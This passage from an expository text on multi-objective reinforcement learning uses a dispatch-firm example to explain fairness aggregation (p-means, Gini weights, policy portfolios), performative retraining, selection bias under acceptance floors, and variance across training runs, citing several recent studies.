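With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean (the Nth root of the product of the scores). At minus infinity, it is the lowest score. Lowering p gives the worst-off group more influence, so the best roster changes from C to G to H.

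The *generalised Gini function* does something similar with weights. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

Gini score = w₁ × lowest + w₂ × second lowest + …, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ …

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, used earlier for a polarised version of B, G scores highest at 51.8, ahead of H at 50 and C at 48.4. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, H scores highest. In their review of fairness in multi-objective learning, Vamplew and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that use this function, one of them on transport networks. They also cite a proposal to use the geometric mean, whose ranking doesn't depend on the scale each group uses. If the night drivers' scores all doubled, the lowest-score rule would switch from H to G, but the geometric mean would still choose G.

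If a firm held a vote instead of choosing p, the majority could impose its favourite roster on everyone else. If day drivers made up 55 per cent of the workforce and everyone voted for their favourite, C would win and the night drivers would be back at 28.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, compute a short list of policies, which they call a *portfolio*. For every p up to 1, the portfolio must contain a policy that achieves at least α times the best possible p-mean, where α is a chosen tolerance. In the example, G achieves 88 per cent of the best lowest score (44 out of 50), 92 per cent of the best average (57 out of 62), and at least 88 per cent of the best p-mean for every p in between. With α at 0.85, the portfolio could therefore consist of G alone. At 0.9 it needs a second roster, such as H, and at 0.95 it needs all three.

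The algorithm starts with a very low p and finds the best policy there. It then searches for a higher p up to which this policy is still good enough, finds the best policy for that p, and repeats until it reaches 1. Kim and colleagues prove that the size of the portfolio grows at most in proportion to

ln κ / ln(1/α)

where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest, and all rewards must be positive. The number of groups doesn't appear in this bound. Raising α from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the bound almost five times larger.

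They report that small portfolios were nearly optimal across all p in three domains, using both synthetic and real data. In one example, a health programme with a limited budget has to decide which participants to contact. With α at 0.6, the portfolio had three policies, and charts compare their effects on people of different ages and levels of education. A guarantee of 60 per cent is weak, though a policy can do much better than its guarantee. The charts should help staff see who gains and who loses, but they don't show that participants would accept any of the three policies.

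Using the p-mean also requires assumptions that the groups may dispute. It gives every group equal weight, so 20 night drivers would count as much as 480 day drivers unless the firm changed the formula. The firm must also assume that a score of 50 means the same to both groups. The order of averaging matters here too. If another policy reversed C's scores, giving night drivers 96 and day drivers 28, the firm could alternate the two each week. Each group would then average 62, which is higher than the lowest group average under H, but in any given week one group would score 28. The method of Kim and colleagues works with either order, so the firm still has to choose one.

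Groups may also disagree about which objectives matter. Vamplew and colleagues suggest learning a set of policies in advance, giving each stakeholder their own utility function over all the objectives, and combining the results with the Gini function. In 2024, they knew of no agent that did all of this.

### Should people see the whole list?

The usual argument for shortening the list is that people can't sensibly compare dozens of policies. Li and Guo argue that a long list adds irrelevant options as well as work. Osika and colleagues also point to the mental effort, especially for people without clear preferences. Kim and colleagues add that a Pareto front gives no guidance on how to weigh one group's interests against another's. These arguments are plausible, and the Belgian lockdown policies illustrate them, since many differed only in timing. But these papers don't measure the burden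 on people, and Zeng lists fatigue as an open question.

The opposite worry is that narrowing too early hides options people would have wanted, and there is some evidence for this from simulations. Zeng's bounds trapped the search on the half-cheetah. Li and Guo ran into the same problem in their early experiments and now reserve 20 per cent of the policies for exploration. Without that reserve, the best policy for a simulated walking robot was 8.61 from the target instead of 8.05, though on two other robots the reserve made almost no difference.

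Much of this conflict disappears if the firm learns many policies but shows only a few. Learning takes computing time and shortening the list saves people's time, so the firm can train first and shorten the list afterwards. Zeng tested a version of this with E-NAUTILUS, an existing method used after training has produced a front. It starts from a point worse than every policy on the front and offers the user a few options that each improve on all objectives. The user picks one, and the next options improve on it, until the user reaches the front. With three options in each of three rounds, the final policies were not consistently better or worse than those from Zeng's own method, which collects the user's preferences during training.

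Training a whole set of policies can be impractical, particularly with many groups, and then the options have to be narrowed somewhat early on. The dispatch firm has two objectives and a simulator, so it can probably train the full set. It could then show drivers three or four policies, each with a description of a typical week, and let them ask for others from the set.

It should also tell them how it made the short list, because the method can decide the outcome before the discussion starts. A list built from average acceptance would leave out G and H. A portfolio with a tolerance of 85 per cent might contain only G, and a night driver who would have argued for H would not know it existed.

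## What retraining does to the choice

Suppose the dispatch firm chose C a year ago because it performed best among the policies with an acceptance of at least 60. The firm has since gained new customers and hired new drivers, so it retrains the agent and applies the same rule. If the same rule now leads to a different policy, the firm needs to know why. The new customers and drivers may be the cause, but two training runs can also give different results under the same conditions.

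### Three kinds of change

A change in preferences is the easiest to handle, because the scores stay at A (100, 20), B (90, 50), C (70, 62) and D (60, 80). The firm can switch policies without new training, but only to one it has already learned. If it trained with weighted sums, it never found C, so a new acceptance floor of 60 would force it to run D.

A change in the environment moves the front. Suppose roadworks close the ring road for a year. The four policies might now score A (80, 15), B (75, 42), C (68, 61) and D (59, 80). With a weight of 0.6 on performance, B used to be the best policy, but D now scores 67.4 and B only 61.8, so the choice changes to D even though nobody's preferences have changed. Rescoring the old policies may not be enough, because an agent trained on the new roads might find a policy that scores (78, 55), which is better than B on both objectives.

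In the third case, the policy itself causes the change. Drivers who get long pick-ups every day may come to resent them or get used to them. Either way, deploying the policy makes the earlier acceptance scores inaccurate, and each retrained policy changes drivers' acceptance again.

The firm can partly tell these cases apart by asking drivers every few months to rate the same written description of a shift. If the ratings hold steady but C now produces worse shifts, the environment has changed. If the ratings fall, the drivers' reactions have changed. Comparing the ratings with those from a depot that never ran C would help the firm judge whether C caused the change.

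### When the policy moves its own target

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study the third case mathematically. In their model, the rewards and transition probabilities both depend on the policy in use. Their example is self-driving cars, which may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. The model has only one reward, so a dispatch firm would first have to combine performance and acceptance into a single reward.

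A policy is *performatively optimal* if no other policy would get more reward when each is judged in the environment that results from deploying it. A policy is *performatively stable* if no other policy would get more reward in the environment that the current policy has produced. An agent that retrains on current data stops changing only when it reaches a stable policy, which may not be optimal.

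Their example has one state and two actions. In dispatch terms, let the actions be short jobs and long pick-ups, and let θ be the share of short jobs:

reward for a short job = 0.5 − εθ

reward for a long pick-up = 0.5 + εθ

One interpretation is that as drivers get more short jobs, they accept long pick-ups more willingly but value short jobs less. With ε = 0.2, if the firm assigns only long pick-ups, both actions have a reward of 0.5, so the policy is stable. If a quarter of the jobs are short, the reward is 0.45 for short jobs and 0.55 for long pick-ups, and the average is 0.525, the highest possible. But if the agent retrains at this point, it assigns only long pick-ups, because they have the higher reward. Drivers then lose the goodwill that the short jobs created, and the average falls back to 0.5.

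Repeated retraining can also fail to settle. Mandal and colleagues therefore add a penalty that discourages large swings. At each round, the agent maximises

Σ d × reward − (λ/2) Σ d²

where d is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. They prove that retraining converges to a stable policy for this penalised problem if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴

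S is the number of states. The sensitivities εᵣ and εₚ limit how much the rewards and transition probabilities can change for a given change in d. So the environment must respond smoothly, and the more strongly it responds, the larger the penalty must be.

The guarantee requires a much larger λ than is needed in practice. In the example with short and long jobs, with γ at 0.9, εᵣ is 0.02 and λ would have to exceed 4,800. The penalty would far outweigh the rewards, and the agent would assign half of each kind of job regardless of what the drivers thought. Solving the example directly shows that any λ above 0.02 is enough. At 0.04, retraining leads to one short job in three and an average reward of 0.522, close to the best possible.

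Convergence can also take a long time. If λ is twice the required minimum, the theorem's upper bound is 22 rounds for d to come within 0.1 of its stable value (the entries of d sum to 10 here). With monthly retraining, that is nearly two years, during which the drivers and the roads must not change for any other reason.

An acceptance floor makes the response abrupt, so the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose drivers rate C at 62 when they are used to D's easier shifts, but at 58 after a month of C. With a floor of 60, the firm drops C and runs D. A month later, drivers try C for a few days and again rate it at 62, so the firm brings it back. Neither policy is stable, and performance changes by ten points with each switch.

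One solution is to include the factors that change in the state, as the models of trust and engagement did for adherence. If the agent tracks how tired drivers are of long pick-ups, it can learn to ration them, and the drivers' response becomes an ordinary part of the environment. The firm then needs an accurate model of that response and suitable data. After deployment, however, it observes drivers only under the policy it is running, so a year of running D would reveal little about how they now feel about long pick-ups.

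### How small differences change the policy

Suppose nothing has changed, but a new survey puts C's acceptance at 59 instead of 62. With a floor of 60, the firm switches to D and loses 10 points of performance. If a different 100 drivers answered each survey and their scores had a standard deviation of 20, each average would have a standard error of 2. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 2.8, so a three-point fall could easily occur by chance.

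A training run can also miss a policy. The rule that picks the policy closest to the ideal point first rescales each objective to the range of the policies found. If a run misses A, the best performance found is 90 instead of 100, and the worst acceptance is 50 instead of 20. B becomes (1, 0) on the new scale, at a distance of 1 from the ideal, while C is 0.90 away. The rule now picks C instead of B, although the scores of B, C and D have not changed.

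The other rules have weaknesses of their own:

| Rule | All four found | C scored 59, or missing | A missing | B missing | D missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.6 on performance | B | B | B | A or D | B |
| Acceptance of at least 60 | C | D | C | C | C |
| Largest product | D | D | D | D | B |
| Smallest distance to the ideal | B | B | C | C | B |

The weighted sum looks the most robust unless B is missing. In that case A and D tie, and drivers could end up with a policy whose acceptance is either 20 or 80. The choice under the floor depends on C, the only policy close to the floor.

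Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, explain why floors are so sensitive. If an error in the estimated score makes the agent prefer the wrong action, the loss can't exceed that error with a weighted sum, but has no such limit with a floor. In their example, one action is worth (10, 5) and another (8.5, 6). Utility is the second number, minus 100 if the first is at or below a threshold, which they print as 0.88 but presumably meant as 8.8. Overestimating 8.5 by 0.5 makes the second action look better by one point, but choosing it lowers utility from 5 to −94.

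### Passing the floor by luck

Retraining produces new candidates, and each has a chance of looking better than it is. Suppose ten policies all have a true acceptance of 58, and the firm measures each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 2. A single policy reaches the floor of 60 if its error is at least one standard deviation above zero, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is

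1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

The highest of the ten measurements will be about 61 on average. A manager who sees only that number would think the policy exceeds the floor by about a point.

This is *selection bias*, in which picking candidates by a noisy score favours those with lucky errors. It can also build up over time. A firm that retrains every month, each time testing one policy with a true acceptance of 58, has the same 82 per cent chance of approving at least one in ten months. The floor rule worsens the bias because it selects the best-performing policy among those that pass. If performance and acceptance conflict, that policy will often be one that barely passes.

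The calculation assumes independent errors. If the firm scores all ten policies with the same model of drivers' answers, the errors may be nearly identical. The chance of approving a bad policy is then closer to 16 per cent. But when the model's scores are too high, all ten policies may pass, and the firm will have no warning of the error.

### Twenty runs of the same task

Ding and colleagues trained an agent many times on the same task to see how often it found the right policy. The task, Space Traders, has two objectives and a floor, which applies to mission success rather than acceptance. A ship delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment. For each leg, the agent chooses a slow indirect route that always succeeds, a direct route that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or instant teleportation, which succeeds 85 per cent of the time. The goal is the fastest policy with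 an overall success rate of at least 88 per cent.

There are nine fixed combinations of routes. These five matter most:

| Outward trip | Return trip | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 0.90 | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| Indirect | Teleport | 0.85 | 12.0 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 |

The right answer is to go out directly and return indirectly. Like C, this policy lies in a dent in the Pareto front, so weighted sums miss it. A firm willing to mix policies could do better by flying indirectly both ways one time in five and teleporting out otherwise, which would average 88 per cent success and a time of 11.2. Ding and colleagues consider only policies without randomness, because some applications may not accept random ones.

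Standard multi-objective Q-learning chooses the wrong route for the return trip. A ship that has reached the second planet has no success reward yet, whether its outward trip was risky or safe. The agent therefore judges the direct return by its own 90 per cent success rate, which meets the 88 per cent floor, and chooses it because it is faster. With a direct return, only an indirect outward trip keeps the whole mission's success rate above the floor, so the agent's policy takes 5.4 units longer than necessary.

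Ding and colleagues tried three remedies. The first subtracts a point from the reward for every failure, which gives the agent a record of the risk it has already taken. The second, called MOSS, also keeps statistics on missions that never reached the second planet. The third makes the agent commit to one of the nine complete policies before it sets out. They trained each method in 20 runs of 20,000 missions with a constant learning rate, and in another 20 with a rate that decays to zero. The learning rate determines how far each new result moves the agent's estimates. The table shows how many runs ended with the right policy.

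| Method | Constant rate | Decaying rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0 |
| Redesigned reward | 10 | 20 |
| MOSS | 15 | 20 |
| Commitment to a whole policy | 14 | 20 |

The last row shows the effect of noise alone, because committing in advance removes the difficulty with the return trip. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the estimated success rate of the right policy fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.02, which equals the margin between 0.90 and the floor. A rough calculation from this predicts about 13 correct runs out of 20, and 14 were observed. In one run, a policy with a true success rate of 81 per cent briefly looked best after several lucky missions in a row.

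The decaying rate removed this noise, but it didn't always lead to the right policy. All 20 standard runs produced the same wrong policy. When Ding and colleagues inserted an extra stop on the direct outward route, the redesigned reward also failed in all 20 runs, because the penalty for failure now came too late to affect the agent's record. When they changed the travel times so that another policy was best, MOSS failed in every run. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that the chosen policy is correct.

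Committing to a whole policy worked well on both variants with a decaying rate, giving 20 and 19 correct runs. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions, two states give nine policies, and ten states would give 59,049.

Each run of Space Traders learns one policy, so the experiment can't measure how much a whole front varies. Space Traders is also a tiny problem, and the agent stores every estimate in a table. Ding and colleagues expect more trouble with neural networks, which add their own errors. They also point out that widely used multi-objective benchmarks contain little randomness, so results on them may overstate how dependable retraining would be with real drivers.

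### Variation in single-objective training

The other evidence on repeated training comes from agents with one reward. It can't show how trade-offs change between runs, but it shows how much results can vary even without the added difficulty of a second objective.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate three kinds of variation: over time within a training run, between training runs, and between episodes of a finished policy. For each, they measure the typical spread and the average of the worst cases, and the two measures can give very different pictures. Suppose ten retrainings give acceptance scores of 60, 61, 61, 62, 62, 62, 62, 63, 63 and 44. The middle half of the scores are within about a point of each other, but the worst tenth is a single run at 44. A firm that retrains once can't know whether it got one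 of the nine ordinary runs or the bad one.

Chan and colleagues applied their measures to common algorithms on simulated control tasks and 60 Atari games, and found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. A firm might sensibly prefer an algorithm that performs slightly worse but rarely fails, particularly if drivers have to work with the result.

A training run produces a long series of policies, and performance can fall as well as rise along the way, so someone has to choose which policy to keep. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) compare keeping the last policy, keeping the one with the best recent training episodes, and stopping at intervals to test the current policy on five fresh episodes, then keeping the one that tests best. They trained PPO, a standard algorithm, on seven simulated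 control tasks, with 30 runs on each, and estimated the true quality of each policy from 500 separate starting positions.

Testing on fresh episodes chose a better policy than either alternative in about 66 per cent of comparisons. It helped most when performance had fallen far below its earlier peak, and in the worst of these cases it beat the last policy every time. The tests used about 20 per cent as many resources as the learning. But keeping the last policy was often good enough. Its median accuracy, which measures how much of the achievable improvement it kept, was above 0.75 in 20 of the 21 combinations of task and training stage.

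With two objectives, the firm must choose a selection rule before it can say which version is best. If the rule is a minimum score on one objective and the firm tests many versions on five episodes each, one is likely to pass by luck. The firm can use those five episodes to choose a policy, but it needs a separate set to measure how good that policy is.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, show how variation between runs can mislead people who compare rewards. They trained a language model to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. One reward design counted only correct decisions. The other added a bonus when the model's written reasoning affected its decision. The model received a single number either way, so this is not multi-objective learning. For each design, they ran the training three times and measured how far decisions depended on what the reasoning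 said:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| With the bonus | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

The bonus appears to help in the second pair of runs and to do harm in the third. All six results are statistically significant if each conversation counts as a separate observation. But the runs with the first reward differ by 0.18, while the averages for the two designs differ by less than 0.06. Mendi and Bent conclude that rewards should be compared by training run, not by conversation. The dispatch firm would make the same mistake if it trained one agent with a new acceptance reward, tested it on 10,000 deliveries and treated them as 10,000 pieces of evidence about the reward.

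### More runs and better measurements

The remedy is to train several times under each condition. Three runs per condition, as in the language-model study, are barely enough. There are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so even if every result in one group is better than every result in the other, an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.10. Five runs per condition lower the smallest possible p-value to about 0.008, but they require ten training runs instead of two, and each run may have to produce a whole Pareto front.

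Using several runs also reduces the chance of missing a policy. If each run independently has a 30 per cent chance of missing A, the chance that three runs all miss it is less than 3 per cent. But pooling their results increases the number of candidates, which increases the selection bias. If thirty policies instead of ten have a true acceptance of 58, the chance that at least one passes the floor rises from 82 to 99 per cent.

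Fresh evaluation episodes deal with this second problem. The firm chooses a policy using one set of episodes and surveys, then measures only that policy again on a new set. Luck in the first test doesn't affect the second, so a policy with a true acceptance of 58 has only a 16 per cent chance of passing the second test. The firm has to stop after that test, because working down the list until some policy passes twice would bring back the bias. Requiring two passes also rejects some good policies, since one with a true acceptance of 62 fails at least one of the two tests about 29 per cent of the time.

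More episodes take computing time in a simulator, but with real drivers they require more surveys and more weeks under policies that may turn out to be bad. Four times as many survey answers would halve the standard error from 2 to 1 and reduce the chance that at least one of ten candidates passes by luck from 82 to 21 per cent.

Reporting an interval for each objective shows the remaining uncertainty. With a standard error of 2, the firm would need a measured acceptance of about 63.3 to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the floor, so C's 62 wouldn't be enough. D is the cautious choice, but its performance is 10 points lower. If about 270 drivers answered instead of 100, a score of 62 would just be enough. Even then, a policy whose true acceptance is exactly 62 would score 62 or higher only half the time. The firm also needs an interval for performance, because the 10 points it expects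 to lose are an estimate too.

Intervals can also prevent needless switching. The firm could keep C unless a new survey gives good evidence that its acceptance is below 60, which a single score of 59 would not. This rule protects drivers from frequent changes, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone unhappy with the current policy. Drivers should have a say in the rule before it is applied.

Fixed scaling solves the problem of the missing A. If the firm and its drivers agree once that performance runs from 60 to 100 and acceptance from 20 to 80, B stays 0.56 from the ideal point and C 0.81, whichever policies a new run finds. The agreed ranges will go out of date if the front really moves, so someone has to decide when to revise them, but that is still better than having them change unnoticed because a training run failed.

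### Comparing old and retrained policies

None of these remedies alone shows whether conditions have changed. To find out, the firm should keep its old policies and retest them alongside the retrained ones. Suppose it does this for C after the roadworks begin, and also trains five new policies under each set of conditions, using the same selection rule each time. The table gives invented acceptance scores.

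| | Old conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| C, unchanged | 62 | 57 |
| Retrained, five runs | 59, 61, 62, 63, 65 | 58, 60, 61, 62, 64 |
| Average of retrained runs | 62 | 61 |

The policy in the first row is the same in both columns, so training noise can't explain its fall from 62 to 57, which must come from the new conditions, apart from measurement error. The five retrained policies face the same conditions within each column, so their spread of six points comes from training and measurement. Under the new conditions, they average four points more than C, which is the benefit of adapting to the roadworks.

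A firm that trained only once and never tested C again could draw opposite conclusions depending on which run it got. If it got the run that scored 58, it would see a fall from 62 and might blame the new training. If it got the run that scored 64, it would think the roadworks had made drivers happier. A firm also needs the same table for performance, because a retrained policy may gain acceptance simply by moving along the front towards D.

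The comparison is more precise if every policy faces the same orders and traffic. Echevarrieta and colleagues did something similar when they started all the policies on a task from the same 500 positions. A simulator makes this easy, as long as the firm has updated its model of drivers' reactions. With real drivers, the firm can't repeat the same day under a second policy, so it would have to assign shifts or depots to policies at random.

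If acceptance responds to the deployed policy, the order of the tests also matters. Drivers who have just spent three months under D may rate C differently from drivers who have always worked under C. The firm could run each policy in a separate group of depots long enough for drivers to get used to it, but this would be slow, and some drivers would spend months under a policy the firm may already suspect is worse.

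Old policies are also useful as candidates, because the firm can keep its current policy if no retrained one is clearly better under the new conditions. Storing a policy costs almost nothing, but each extra candidate needs testing and slightly increases the selection bias.

### Households that keep changing

In some systems, conditions change too often for this procedure to work. A water heater's controller may have to adapt when a baby arrives, a teenager leaves home or someone starts working nights. Training it from scratch each time would take far more data than a family can supply, and the family would have cold showers while the controller learned.

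*Meta-learning* prepares an agent for such changes by training it on many tasks, so that it can adapt to a new one from little data. For the water heater, each task would be a simulated household with its own habits and preferences. The result is either a starting policy that can adapt to a household after a few days of hot-water use, or a network that identifies the type of household and changes its behaviour accordingly.

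Fast adaptation moves most of the work to the initial training, which needs data from a wide range of households. Recordings from five heaters, the number in the hot-water study, would hardly cover night workers and families with small children. Fast adaptation also makes the controller more likely to respond to noise as if it were a real change. If guests stay for a weekend, it may adjust to a larger household and heat too much water for the following week. Designers can require more evidence before the controller adapts, but then a family whose habits really have changed gets cold water for longer.
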